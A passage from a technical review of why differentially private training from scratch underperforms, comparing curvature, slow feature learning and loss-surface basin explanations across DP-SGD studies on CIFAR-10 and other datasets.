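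They found the same pattern when they tracked the trace while training a vision transformer (an image network built from attention layers) on CIFAR-100 at ε = 2. When training started from random weights, the trace rose to a high value within five passes over the data and stayed high until about the fortieth pass. During fine-tuning, it fell quickly. This would explain why private training from scratch often starts well and then slows down.

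Bu and colleagues also separated the effects of clipping and noise by training each model normally, with clipping only, with noise only, and with both. They trained two models from random weights, a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and the language model GPT2-Large on Python code at ε = 8. They also fine-tuned two pretrained models, a larger vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and GPT2-Large on restaurant descriptions, both at ε = 1. Clipping alone barely changed how fast the models learned. Noise severely slowed training from scratch, but private fine-tuning stayed close to ordinary fine-tuning. They conclude that noise is the main cause of the performance loss in pretraining, and name clipping as the main cause of the much smaller loss in fine-tuning.

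The first conclusion has better support than the second, which is hard to reconcile with Bu and colleagues' finding that clipping alone is nearly harmless. The size of the contrast is also uncertain. The image comparison changes the model and the dataset as well as the starting point. The noisy image runs also used the highest of the four learning rates tried, so a higher one might have worked better. The trace measurements use the same architecture and dataset for both stages, which avoids the first problem. They show that high curvature and slow private training occur together, as the formula predicts, but not that curvature is the only reason pretraining helps.

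### A lower bound on the noise

Better accounting can reduce the noise that a given ε requires, but only up to a point. In January 2026, Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, proved a limit for a single pass over shuffled data, divided into M batches. Either the noise multiplier satisfies

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)

or an attacker can do substantially better than guessing.

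Their proof constructs the attack. The attacker wants to know whether one particular image was in the training data and already knows the clipped gradients of all the others. The attack has three steps.

1. Subtract the known gradients from each noisy update.
2. Measure how far the remainder points in the direction of the target image's gradient, in units of the noise. If the image was absent, this gives M random numbers from a standard normal distribution. If it was present, one of them is larger by 1/σ.
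3. Look at the largest of the M numbers, and decide that the image was present if it exceeds a threshold.

The largest of M standard normal numbers is typically no more than about √(2 ln M). If 1/σ is greater than that, the shifted number tends to stand out. Ertan and van Dijk measure the attacker's success by κ, the greatest distance between the attacker's error rates and those of random guessing. If σ is below the limit, then

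κ ≥ (1/√8)(1 − 1/√(4π ln M))

For CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 128, the number of batches M is 390 and the limit on σ is 0.29. If σ is below this limit, the attacker can reduce the sum of the false positive and false negative rates to about 0.56, compared with 1 for guessing. The limit falls very slowly as the dataset grows, and is still 0.17 with 23 million batches.

The theorem assumes that the target's gradient reaches the full clipping norm and that the attacker sees every update. A user who downloads only the finished model sees much less, but Sander and colleagues point out that researchers have proved a better guarantee for such users only when the model is convex. Ertan and van Dijk extend their result to the random sampling of standard DP-SGD, where the limit on σ is the same and the bound on κ is about 63% as large. They leave training with several passes as an open problem.

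A σ that only just meets the limit is far too small for useful privacy. At σ = 0.29 and a batch size of 128, an accountant for shuffled data gives an ε of at least 19.5 after one pass and at least 219 after 25 passes. De and colleagues used σ values from 3 to 40, well above the limit, so the theorem does not restrict their results.

Ertan and van Dijk also trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with noise exactly at the limit. Accuracy after 25 passes fell from 82.2% to 43.4% at a batch size of 128, and from 54.5% to 48.3% at 4,096. These figures probably overstate the unavoidable loss, because Ertan and van Dijk tuned the optimizer without noise and kept those settings, whereas De and colleagues retuned for private training. Much of the drop at a batch size of 128 comes from the small batch. With σ = 0.29 and a batch of 128, the noise per weight is about three times what De and colleagues'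 16-layer network had at ε = 8, even though their σ was ten times as large.

The theorem holds for any initial weights, so it applies to private fine-tuning too. It sets a minimum amount of noise for private training, but it cannot explain why the same noise harms a network much more when it starts from random weights.

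## Why learning image features from random weights takes too many steps

The same amount of noise harms a network that starts from random weights more than one that starts with good features. Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, attribute the difference to how fast the two learn. Noise forces a low learning rate and the privacy budget limits the number of steps, so a network that has to learn its own edge and texture detectors from private images is still far from finished when the budget runs out. Tramèr and Boneh tested this explanation by training private classifiers on handcrafted features, which don't have to be learned.

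### How a ScatterNet describes an image

The features come from the ScatterNet of Edouard Oyallon and Stéphane Mallat. Its wavelet filters are small striped patterns, each responding to edges of a particular width and angle. The network processes an image's red, green and blue channels separately.

1. Filter the channel with wavelets of two widths, each at eight angles, to get 16 filtered images.
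2. Replace every value with its magnitude, which records how strong the pattern is at that point but not exactly how its stripes line up.
3. Filter the eight narrow-wavelet images again with the eight wide wavelets, and take magnitudes again, to get 64 more images.
4. Average all of these, and the original channel, over small patches, which shrinks each from 32 × 32 to 8 × 8.

That makes 1 + 16 + 64 = 81 small images per colour, or 243 channels for the three colours. Each channel has 64 values, so the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image become 15,552. The averaging in step 4 makes the result insensitive to small shifts of the object.

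The transform uses no privacy budget. In the simplest version, DP-SGD trains only a linear classifier with 15,552 weights for each of the ten classes, about 155,000 in total.

Tramèr and Boneh also use a little of the privacy budget to rescale each of the 243 channels by its mean and variance over the training set. Those values come from private images, so they add noise to the statistics. The improvement from rescaling justifies this use of the budget. In training without noise, the linear classifier reached 58.0% accuracy after 20 passes over the data on the raw features and 70.7% on the rescaled ones, close to its maximum of 71.1%. A linear classifier can represent the same functions with or without this rescaling, so the gain came from faster training.

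### Accuracy with and without privacy

For comparison, Tramèr and Boneh retuned the network of Papernot and colleagues, then the most accurate private CIFAR-10 network at a similar budget. That network is end-to-end, meaning it learns everything directly from the pixels. They also trained a small convolutional network on top of the ScatterNet. The table gives average test accuracies.

| Model | Trained weights | Without privacy | ε = 3 | Loss (points) |
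|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScatterNet + linear classifier | 155,000 | 71.1% | 67.0% | 4.1 |
| ScatterNet + small network | 187,000 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 |
| End-to-end network | 551,000 | 80.0% | 59.2% | 20.8 |

The end-to-end network is the most accurate of the three models without privacy but the least accurate at ε = 3, because privacy lowers its accuracy by more than four times as many points as it does for either ScatterNet model. De and colleagues list ScatterNet accuracies of 60.3% at ε = 1 and 67.2% at ε = 2. At ε = 2.6, the linear ScatterNet classifier matched the accuracy that Papernot and colleagues had reported at ε = 7.53.

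The ScatterNet models were also much easier to tune. Tramèr and Boneh tried a grid of batch sizes, learning rates and training lengths at ε = 3. The worst setting for the linear ScatterNet classifier gave 59.5% accuracy, slightly better than the best setting for the end-to-end network, 59.2%. The medians were further apart, at 65.4% and 52.5%. A model that works with almost any setting needs fewer tuning runs, so tuning leaks less about the training data.

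Having fewer weights to train does not explain the linear ScatterNet classifier's advantage. Tramèr and Boneh cut the end-to-end network from 551,000 weights to 168,000, about the size of the linear classifier, and its accuracy at ε = 3 rose from 59.2% to 60.7%. This beat the worst ScatterNet setting but was still 6.3 points below the tuned linear classifier's average. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the linear ScatterNet classifier was more accurate than the end-to-end network (89.5% against 86.1% at ε = 2.7) even though it had more weights (40,000 against 26,000).

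### Training with and without noise

After ruling out size, Tramèr and Boneh looked at how fast each model learns. For CIFAR-10, they chose a low learning rate of 0.25, which was close to the best for training with noise, and a high rate of 4, which was close to the best without it. They trained the ScatterNet models and the end-to-end network at both rates, with and without noise, for 60 passes over the data in batches of 512, or about 5,900 steps. They clipped gradients to the same length in every run, so only the noise and the learning rate varied for a given model.

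At the high learning rate, every model learned quickly without noise, but adding noise ruined the training. At the low rate, noise made little difference to any model, but even without noise the end-to-end network learned slowly, while the ScatterNet models learned fast. Tramèr and Boneh found the same pattern on Fashion-MNIST and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

The noise does much of its harm indirectly, by ruling out the large steps that an end-to-end network needs to learn its features in the time available.

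A simplified calculation shows why a low learning rate can be harmless for one model and crippling for another. Suppose that the loss along one direction is ½λw², where w is the remaining error and λ is the curvature. The gradient is λw, so a step with learning rate η multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. After T steps, the fraction of the error that remains is about

e^(−ηλT)

With a learning rate of η = 0.01 and T = 1,000 steps, less than 0.01% of the error remains in a steep direction with λ = 1, but 90% remains in a shallow direction with λ = 0.01. Raising η to 0.16 reduces the error remaining in the shallow direction to 20%. However, noise with variance s² continually perturbs the weights, and the loss this adds in the steep direction settles at roughly ηs²/4, so the higher learning rate makes that added loss about 16 times as large.

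On this account, good features help because they put what the classifier still has to learn in directions where small steps are enough. A random network has to do much of its useful learning in shallow directions. This also fits Bu and colleagues' finding that total curvature is high when training from scratch, because steep directions limit the learning rate, which slows learning in the shallow ones. The account goes beyond Tramèr and Boneh's evidence, though. They compared training speeds, not curvatures, and their CIFAR-10 evidence about end-to-end learning comes from a small network of a kind that is no longer competitive.

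### Ten times more private data

If too few useful steps are the problem, more private data should help, because the same ε then allows more steps, less noise per step, or some of both.

Tramèr and Boneh tested this with 500,000 extra images from Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures from the web. Carmon and colleagues had selected these images for their resemblance to the ten CIFAR-10 classes and labelled them with a classifier. Tramèr and Boneh trained private models on 10,000 to 550,000 images, all at ε = 3 with a batch size of 8,192, and searched for the best learning rate and training length for each dataset size. The end-to-end network needed about ten times as much private data as CIFAR-10 provides to outperform models trained on handcrafted features.

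With more data, the best runs were longer and used higher learning rates. But the search allowed at most about 730 steps at any dataset size, so much of the benefit of extra data must have come from lower noise, which made larger steps safe. This agrees with the learning-rate experiment.

The extra images differ slightly in distribution from real CIFAR-10 data, although Tramèr and Boneh found that adding them did not reduce accuracy in training without privacy. Their labels came from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, so the extra examples partly depend on the original ones, and the stated ε may be slightly too low. Neither problem is likely to explain a tenfold difference. A hospital may be unable to collect ten times as many patient scans. Tramèr and Boneh therefore also tried features learned from public images, which performed much better than the handcrafted ones.

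### Where ScatterNets stand now

The factor of ten applies to the 2020 end-to-end network. In 2022, De and colleagues outperformed the ScatterNets at ε = 3 with better-tuned Wide-ResNets trained on the original 50,000 images.

| ε | ScatterNet | 16-layer Wide-ResNet | 40-layer Wide-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 56.8% | 56.4% |
| 2 | 67.2% | 64.9% | 65.9% |
| 3 | 69.3% | 69.2% | 70.7% |

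The ScatterNet still beats the better Wide-ResNet by 3.5 points at ε = 1 and 1.3 points at ε = 2. De and colleagues think it does well at small privacy budgets because it needs few updates. But its accuracy is limited even without privacy. Tramèr and Boneh's best non-private ScatterNet model scored 5 points below the 78.8% that the 40-layer Wide-ResNet reaches at ε = 6.

The explanation based on speed is still consistent with the change in the ranking. De and colleagues used a similar principle to choose their techniques. They expected that reducing the number of steps needed to fit the training data without privacy would also raise private accuracy, and they got a large improvement. But the change in the ranking does show that slow learning is partly a property of the training recipe, so the 2020 figures don't reflect only the difficulty of learning features privately.

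The latest from-scratch records at ε = 1 and ε = 2 also beat the ScatterNet results. Hölzl and colleagues hold the record at ε = 2 with a network whose features are only partly learned. It has the handling of rotations and reflections built in, so it has less to learn in training. The comparison is also a little unfair to ScatterNets, because Tramèr and Boneh trained theirs without the data augmentation that helped De and colleagues.

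### Why the best learning rate falls with ε

Tramèr and Boneh found by experiment that noise calls for a lower learning rate. Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings*, derive how much lower. They replace the separate steps of DP-SGD with a continuous random process and bound the expected squared length of the gradient during training. When privacy noise outweighs the ordinary randomness of batches, and without constants and logarithms, the bound is proportional to

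F/(ηT) + η · pL · C²T/(N²ε²)

F is the loss at the start, p is the number of weights, L is the largest curvature in any direction, C is the clipping norm and N is the number of training examples. The first term is the part of the loss that training has not yet removed, and it shrinks as η or T grows. The second is the effect of the noise. Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives the best learning rate:

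η = (Nε/(CT)) · √(F/(pL))

At a fixed number of steps, halving ε halves the best learning rate. The formula has another consequence that bears directly on training from scratch. Multiply both sides by T, and the number of steps disappears from the right:

ηT = (Nε/C) · √(F/(pL))

The product ηT, which appears in the factor e^(−ηλT) above, measures how much learning can happen over the whole run. Doubling the training data or ε increases ηT, but doubling the number of steps does not, because the best learning rate then falls by half. This gives a mathematical reason for the Tiny Images result, and for why a developer can't make up for slow feature learning by training for longer.

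The derivation assumes that the curvature has a finite maximum L, that the network has at least about 10,000 weights, and that the batch noise follows a particular distribution. It uses the learning rate that is best for the bound, which may not be best for test accuracy. The bound also uses pL, the largest possible trace of the Hessian. The trace is much smaller in a network with many flat directions, so the bound probably overstates the harm from noise.

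Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues tested the rule by training linear classifiers on IMDB film reviews and StackOverflow questions, retuning at each ε. The best learning rate for DP-SGD fell roughly in proportion to ε. At very small ε, DP-SGD did badly until they widened their search to include lower learning rates. They also studied a method that uses only the sign of each number in the noisy gradient. Its best learning rate hardly depends on ε, so it is easier to tune, but the two methods have about the same bounds once both are well tuned. Switching to this method would therefore save tuning runs but would not remove the limit on learning.

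None of the experiments used images. For CIFAR-10, the analysis supports one part of Tramèr and Boneh's explanation, that stronger privacy requires smaller steps, but doesn't address the other, that image features are slow to learn.

### Theories of feature learning under noise

Ding, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective*, study that second half in a simple model. Each artificial image has two patches. One contains a fixed pattern v, whose sign, plus or minus, gives the label. The other contains random noise unrelated to the label. In a photograph of a car, the wheel would be the pattern and the background would be the noise. A two-layer network takes both patches as input. Each neuron raises its input to a power q greater than 2 if the input is positive, and outputs zero otherwise.

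Training uses noisy gradient descent on the full dataset. The network can reduce its training loss either by learning the pattern or by memorizing the random patches, and only the pattern helps with new images. The result depends on the signal-to-noise ratio s, the length of the pattern divided by the length of the random patch. Apart from constants and logarithms, the network learns the pattern if

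s^q · N ≥ 1 and s · N · ε ≥ 1

Ordinary training needs only the first condition. Ding and colleagues conclude that private training needs a stronger signal, which would explain why better features help.

The second condition is weak. With q = 3 and 50,000 images, the first condition requires s to be at least 0.027, while the second requires only 0.00002 at ε = 1. The theorem assumes that ε is above 1/√N, so when q is greater than 2, any signal that meets the first condition also meets the second. Private training could need a stronger signal only because of the constants and logarithms that the formula leaves out.

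The simulation is better evidence for the conclusion. At s = 0.6, private training with ε = 5 or ε = 1 learned the pattern much as ordinary training did. At ε = 0.2, the memorized noise was at least as strong as the signal. Raising s to 3 restored normal learning.

In the proof, the bound on the number of steps needed to learn the pattern grows roughly as 1/(η|v|^q), where |v| is the strength of the pattern. With q = 3, halving the pattern's strength makes this bound about eight times as large. The proof can control the effect of the privacy noise only for a number of steps proportional to Nε/η. Weak features therefore need a large ηT, but the privacy noise limits ηT to a value proportional to Nε. The learning-rate analysis of Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues gives the same dependence.

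The model leaves out clipping, so its privacy guarantee holds only with high probability for data drawn from the two-patch model and would not carry over to real photographs. In a small CIFAR-10 experiment, Ding and colleagues added random noise to the training images and trained a 20-layer network at several values of ε. Accuracy fell as the images got noisier, and it fell most at small ε. Noisy images are also harder to learn from without privacy, so the drop alone is weak evidence for the theory, but the larger drop at small ε is consistent with it.

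Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, analyse similar artificial data but include clipping and use standard ReLU neurons. Their bound on the test loss has one part that shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, T, and shrinks faster for stronger features. Another part comes from the privacy noise and is larger for weaker features. At a fixed ε, it grows with √T because taking more steps requires adding more noise at each one. A weak feature therefore takes longer to learn and is more affected by the noise. The bound also implies that training can go on for too long, as De and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10, where accuracy peaked at about 2,500 steps.

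Xu and Chen tested the role of feature strength on CIFAR-10 by adding a blank border to each image and shrinking the result to the original size, so that the object took up less of the picture. At ε = 3, the kind of network that Tramèr and Boneh had used reached 58% accuracy with no border, 51% at a padding ratio of 50%, and 46% at 75%. Shrinking an object also destroys detail that any classifier would need, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of privacy noise.

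Both theories describe two-layer networks that only have to find a single pattern in each image. Neither proof covers a Wide-ResNet, which builds its features in dozens of layers, each dependent on the ones before it. The theory is also unsettled for small networks. Xu and Chen cite work by Shi and colleagues in which privacy noise can improve how well a two-layer network generalizes if the data have very many dimensions. For CIFAR-10, the direct evidence that features are slow to learn is still Tramèr and Boneh's comparison of training speeds.

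## The hypothesis that public data chooses a better region of the loss surface

One explanation for the poor results of private training from scratch is slow learning, and another is that noise sends training towards a bad solution. In *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?*, Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues (2023) propose that training has two phases. The network first moves from its random starting weights into one of many basins, regions of the loss surface within which gradient descent leads to the same low point. It then descends to that point. Some basins are much deeper than others, and the gradient near the start points only weakly towards a good one, so the noise in DP-SGD can push the weights into a worse one. Pretraining on public images determines the basin without this noise, so training on the private data only has to complete the descent.

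The hypothesis starts from the observation that public pretraining helps private training much more than ordinary training. Ganesh and colleagues cite results from Xuechen Li and colleagues for a language model that turns table entries into sentences. Pretraining raises the model's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written text, from 65.7 to 69.5 in ordinary training and from 24.3 to 63.2 in private training at ε = 8. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps private training for a different reason than the usual transfer of knowledge between tasks. But slow feature learning and high curvature would produce the same contrast, because both do the most harm when noise restricts training.

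The idea that noise makes choosing hard comes from research on private selection. Suppose we want to find the k coins most likely to land heads among d biased coins. Without privacy, a number of tosses per coin proportional to log d is enough for any k. Steinke and Ullman proved that a private method needs at least √k · log d, up to a constant. Selection is related to training because one can design a loss function with d basins, one for each coin. But finding the single best basin corresponds to k = 1, where the two formulas agree. Privacy makes selection much harder only when k is large, so the analogy supports the hypothesis only if reaching a good basin involves many separate choices, as it might if each filter in a network had to learn a useful pattern.

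### A problem that needs both kinds of data

Ganesh and colleagues also constructed an artificial problem in which public pretraining provably helps. It builds on a known lower bound for a simpler task, estimating the average of a population from n examples. Each example is a vector of d numbers with length at most 1. For any private method, there is a population on which the expected excess loss is at least proportional to

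d/(ε²n²) + 1/n

The first term is the error added by privacy. Hiding one example among n requires noise of roughly 1/(εn) on each of the d numbers, and the squared errors add up. The second term is ordinary sampling error, which non-private methods also have.

The artificial problem joins two of these tasks. Its size depends on a number p, which here isn't the number of weights in a network. Each example has a long part of p⁴ numbers and a short part of p numbers, and errors in the short part count p times as much as errors in the long part. There are p public examples and p² private ones, and ε is 1. With p = 100, the long part has 100 million numbers, the short part has 100, and there are 100 public examples and 10,000 private ones. The table shows the error that each dataset leaves in each part, ignoring constant factors.

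| | Public examples only | Private examples only |
|---|---|---|
| Long part | 1/p | 1 |
| Short part | 1 | 1/p |

Private data fail on the long part because the error there is p⁴/(p²)² = 1, which does not shrink as p grows. The error from public data on the short part is also 1, since p examples leave an error of 1/p and the weighting multiplies it by p.

The loss function also has a switch that separates training into two phases. Let u be the weights for the long part and v the weights for the short part. The loss is

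L₁(u) + p · q(u) · L₂(v)

where q(u) is 0 at the starting point and rises to 1 when the length of u is close to a fixed value. Training then works as follows.

1. Start with u and v at zero. The switch is off, so the gradient affects only u.
2. Take one ordinary gradient step on the public examples. This sets u to their average, which has an error of about 1/p, and turns the switch on.
3. Run DP-SGD on the private examples to find v. The correct values of v are so small that training needs only tiny steps, and the noise hardly disturbs u.

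The final error is about 1/p, ignoring logarithmic factors, so it shrinks as p grows. Using either dataset alone leaves an error that does not shrink as p grows (both results are in the paper's Theorem 2.1).

A second theorem covers public data from a different source. Every public example has zeros in its short part, so no amount of public data can reveal v. Pretraining still works because the long parts of the public and private examples come from the same distribution. The theorem therefore assumes that the public data contain the right information for the first phase. A developer with unusual private data would want to know whether that assumption holds.

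Enough private data would also solve the problem, despite the word "necessary" in the paper's title. Ganesh and colleagues say that p⁵ private examples would suffice, which is 10 billion for p = 100. The error formula suggests that far fewer are needed. The privacy error in the long part, p⁴/n², falls to 1/p when n = p^2.5, and DP-SGD can match the formula up to logarithmic factors. For p = 100 that is roughly 100,000 examples, ten times as many as the theorem allows. Ganesh and colleagues recommend reading the theorem as evidence that a little public data can greatly reduce the amount of private data needed.

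The theorem gives less support to the idea of basins than to the idea that public data help. In the proof, private training fails because it cannot estimate u accurately. The switch depends only on the length of u, so a private method could turn it on with any vector of the right length and then learn v, but its loss would still be high because u was wrong. Ganesh and colleagues prove the same result for a quadratic loss, which has only one basin, as long as the weights stay within a bounded region. The proof therefore needs one part with very many dimensions and another with few, but not several basins. It would apply just as well to a network that has to learn complicated features and then a simple classifier.

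### Public images before or after private training

If the first phase of training is the most sensitive to noise, noise-free training should help most at the beginning. Ganesh and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by giving a convolutional network a fixed number of noise-free passes over public images and varying how many came before private training and how many came after. In one experiment, the network made 200 passes over 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was highest when all 200 came first, although going beyond 100 added little. In the other, it made 30 passes over 20,000 images from CINIC-10, a larger dataset, and accuracy was again highest when all 30 came first.

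These results fit the hypothesis, but they also fit other explanations. A network that finishes training with many passes over 2,000 public images can overfit to them and lose some of what it learned from the private images. Public images may also help because the network learns useful features from them, and private training can build on those features only if it comes afterward.

It is also unclear which images were used to measure accuracy. In their preprint, Ganesh and colleagues describe dividing all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, including the 10,000 official test images, into 2,000 public and 58,000 private ones, and they describe no separate test set. If the training data did include test images, the reported accuracies are probably too high. The comparison could still be sound, because a random 2,000 public images would include about 330 test images, and memorizing those would favour public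 training at the end, which did worse.

CINIC-10 contains all of CIFAR-10, although Ganesh and colleagues present their CINIC-10 experiment as a test of out-of-distribution public data. Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues made the dataset by combining the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images with 210,000 ImageNet photographs reduced to the same size (*CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*, 2018). Of the 90,000 images in its training split, 20,000 come from the CIFAR-10 training set. A random 20,000 images from this split would include about 4,400 from CIFAR-10, more than twice as many as in the in-distribution experiment, and those images would also be in the private set.

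Ganesh and colleagues don't mention removing the overlap, which would be easy because each CINIC-10 filename records the image's source. Even the ImageNet photographs in CINIC-10 show the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, although Darlow and colleagues note that they are less neatly cropped and centred. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about public images that differ substantially from the private ones.

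### Less noise at the start or at the end

Another experiment avoids public images altogether and changes only when the noise is low. A simple calculation shows why this is a useful test. In a single bowl with curvature λ, each step at learning rate η shrinks the noise left over from earlier steps by the same factor as the remaining error, 1 − ηλ. At the end of T steps, the fraction of the noise from step t that remains is

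(1 − ηλ)^(T−t)

With ηλ = 0.01, noise added 500 steps before the end of training shrinks to less than 1% of its original size by the end, while noise from the last step remains in full. In a fixed bowl, low noise at the end is therefore at least as useful as low noise at the start. If low noise at the start works better, the loss surface can't be behaving like a fixed bowl.

Ganesh and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with less noise in either the first or the last epoch (one pass over the data). The total ε was the same in both cases.

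| ε | Lower noise in first epoch | Lower noise in last epoch | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.7% ± 0.3 | 46.3% ± 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 49.6% ± 0.6 | 48.0% ± 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 54.0% ± 0.8 | 52.0% ± 0.9 | 2.0 |

The clean start did better each time. Two of the differences are about twice the error bars, though the paper does not specify whether these are standard deviations or standard errors. The difference is smallest at ε = 1, where it is close to the error bars, even though the ordinary noise is strongest there and a clean start should matter most. One possible reason is that the cleaner epoch would use an ε of about 0.7 on its own, by the approximation that Sander and colleagues quote, leaving little for the rest of training.

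The networks also had low accuracy. Their best result at ε = 8 was 54.0%, below the 56.8% that De and colleagues reached at ε = 1. The private training used batches of 256, which are inefficient under DP-SGD. An effect of one or two points in these networks may not appear in a network that reaches 81% accuracy. The table also has no run with constant noise, so it cannot show whether a clean start improves on ordinary DP-SGD.

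Other researchers recommend saving privacy budget for later in training. Lee and Kifer (2018), in *Concentrated Differentially Private Gradient Descent with Adaptive per-Iteration Privacy Budget*, point out that gradients shrink as the weights approach the best solution, so later steps need more accurate gradient measurements. Their method checks at each step whether it needs a more accurate gradient and uses more of the budget if so. Ganesh and colleagues accept this strategy for convex problems but argue that neural networks are different.

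But there is evidence that neural networks, too, can benefit from spending more of the privacy budget late in training. *Differentially Private Model Publishing for Deep Learning* (2019) reduces the noise whenever validation accuracy improves by less than a set amount, and reports higher accuracy from reducing noise over time. *DPIS* (2022), which presents a method for choosing training examples by importance, reports that accuracy rises steadily in early training even under heavy noise, and it lowers the noise in a later phase. These findings don't directly contradict the table, since a long low-noise phase may help more than a single low-noise epoch at the end, but they make it hard to claim that early training is generally the most sensitive to noise.

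### Basins in a speech model

The only direct evidence about basins comes from speech recognition. Ganesh and colleagues trained three copies of the ConformerM network on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks.

1. The reference model trained without privacy on all the recordings for 100,000 steps.
2. The private model trained from scratch with a private optimizer on 90% of the recordings for 20,000 steps.
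3. The pretrained model trained without noise on the other 10% for 10,000 steps, then privately on the 90% for 1,000 steps.

Both private runs had ε = 9.8. Ganesh and colleagues then mixed the weights of the three models in different proportions and measured the loss of each mixture on 128 recordings. The loss stayed low between the reference model and the pretrained model, but rose and fell again between the reference model and the private model trained from scratch. The pretrained model was also closer to the reference, at a distance of 671 compared with 1,738 for the model trained from scratch.

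The distances are weak evidence because the private model trained from scratch took 20 times as many noisy steps. Even with the same noise per step, the noise alone would move its weights about 4.5 (√20) times as far, and the longer run also needed more noise per step.

The hill does not show that noise led training to a worse region. Reordering a network's neurons, along with their connections, changes its weights but not its predictions, and a straight line between the two versions can still cross a hill in the loss. A hill can also separate two equally good networks that started from different random weights. Ganesh and colleagues don't state whether their three models had the same starting weights, and they show no second non-private model for comparison. They also didn't plot the loss this way for CIFAR-10, so the evidence for separate basins comes from a different kind of data and network.

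### A private first phase that looks for flat regions

A later method, *Sharpness-Aware Initialization* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), also divides training into two phases, but uses private data for both. The first phase searches for a flat region of the loss surface, where random changes to the weights raise the loss less. The second phase is ordinary DP-SGD.

1. Take the noisy gradient from the previous step and move the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss.
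2. Compute and clip the gradients at this shifted point, then add noise.
3. Return to the original weights and update them with the new noisy gradient.

This favours regions where the loss stays low even after a harmful shift. Reusing the previous noisy gradient uses no extra privacy budget. Park and colleagues had already used these steps throughout private training, but Wang and colleagues found that the surface became flatter early in training and then sharper again. They therefore stop the first phase after 10 or 15 of the 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and give it 80% to 90% of the total ε.

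The table compares the test accuracy of the three methods on two networks built for private training. CNN-Tanh is a small convolutional network, and DPNASNet is the product of an automated design search.

| Network | ε | DP-SGD | Flatness search throughout | Two phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-Tanh | 1 | 45.2% | 45.8% | 51.8% |
| CNN-Tanh | 2 | 56.9% | 58.4% | 60.4% |
| CNN-Tanh | 3 | 61.8% | 63.5% | 64.3% |
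| DPNASNet | 1 | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| DPNASNet | 2 | 66.3% | 67.2% | 67.9% |
| DPNASNet | 3 | 68.4% | 69.9% | 70.2% |

The gains are largest at ε = 1, as one would expect if strong noise early in training does lasting damage. Wang and colleagues also varied the first phase's share of the budget from 65% to 95% for CNN-Tanh at ε = 2, and accuracy was highest when that share was 90%. At first sight, this is better evidence that the first phase is easily harmed by noise than the experiment with a single cleaner epoch.

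However, the learning rate changes along with the noise. It falls from 2.0 in the first phase to 0.1 in the second, while the two comparison methods keep 2.0 throughout. At ε = 2, the clipping norm also falls from 0.2 to 0.1, so one clipped gradient can move the weights only a fortieth as far. Even with twice as many epochs, the second phase's gradients can move the weights in total at most a twentieth as far as the first phase's. Most of the learning therefore has to happen in the first phase, so it is not surprising that most of the budget belongs there. Some of the gain over DP-SGD may also come from the lower learning rate at the end, which reduces the error left by noise.

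Wang and colleagues attribute their results to flatness and do not discuss the choice of a basin. Their mathematical analysis assumes that training starts close to a set of weights that fits all the training data, so the choice of basin, which is the difficult step in Ganesh and colleagues' hypothesis, has already been made. They suggest that public pretraining can help meet this assumption in practice.

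The tests on pretrained networks also fit the basin hypothesis poorly. If pretraining has already chosen the basin, protecting the start of private fine-tuning should no longer help much. At ε = 2, replacing a flatness search throughout training with a two-phase method removed 4% to 9% of the errors of three vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet, compared with 2% to 5% for the two networks trained from scratch. The comparison isn't conclusive because the optimizer and training length also differed, but it gives no sign that the benefit disappears after pretraining.

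### Features, curvature or basins

The three explanations overlap. A network with useful edge and texture detectors is in a different region of the loss surface from one without them, and the curvature there may be lower. Choosing a better region could therefore be the same thing as learning useful features. The hypothesis explains something more only if noise leaves a network stuck in a bad region, rather than just slowing its training.

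Tramèr and Boneh's experiments favour slow learning as the explanation. At a low learning rate, their end-to-end network learned slowly even without noise, so noise could not have pushed it into the wrong basin. Handcrafted features and features learned from public images both helped, even though a linear classifier on fixed features has a convex loss and so no basins to choose between. With features learned from unlabelled ImageNet photographs, their linear classifier reached 92.7% accuracy at ε = 2, close to its 95% without privacy. Good features are enough to explain this result, though Ganesh and colleagues could reply that pretraining had already put the network in a good basin.

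Pretraining on artificial images supports the same conclusion. *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* (2023) compares Tang and colleagues' network, pretrained on randomly generated images, with a method by Nasr and colleagues that treated 4% of the real training images as public. The two had nearly the same accuracy at ε = 1, and at ε = 2 Tang and colleagues' network reached 77.3%, compared with 75.1% for the other method. Artificial images can teach a network to detect general visual patterns, but they can't indicate which solution suits the CIFAR-10 classes because they don't contain objects from those classes, such as cats or ships.

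Noise also seems to do the most harm in the layers that extract features. *Differentially Private Neural Network Training Under the Hidden State Assumption* (2024) studied an 18-layer network under a weaker threat model, in which an attacker sees only the finished weights. The convolutional layers were the most sensitive to noise, while the final classifier layer was largely unaffected. Giving the convolutional layers more of the privacy budget produced the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10. This fits the feature explanation, although the convolutional layers contain nearly all of the network's weights.

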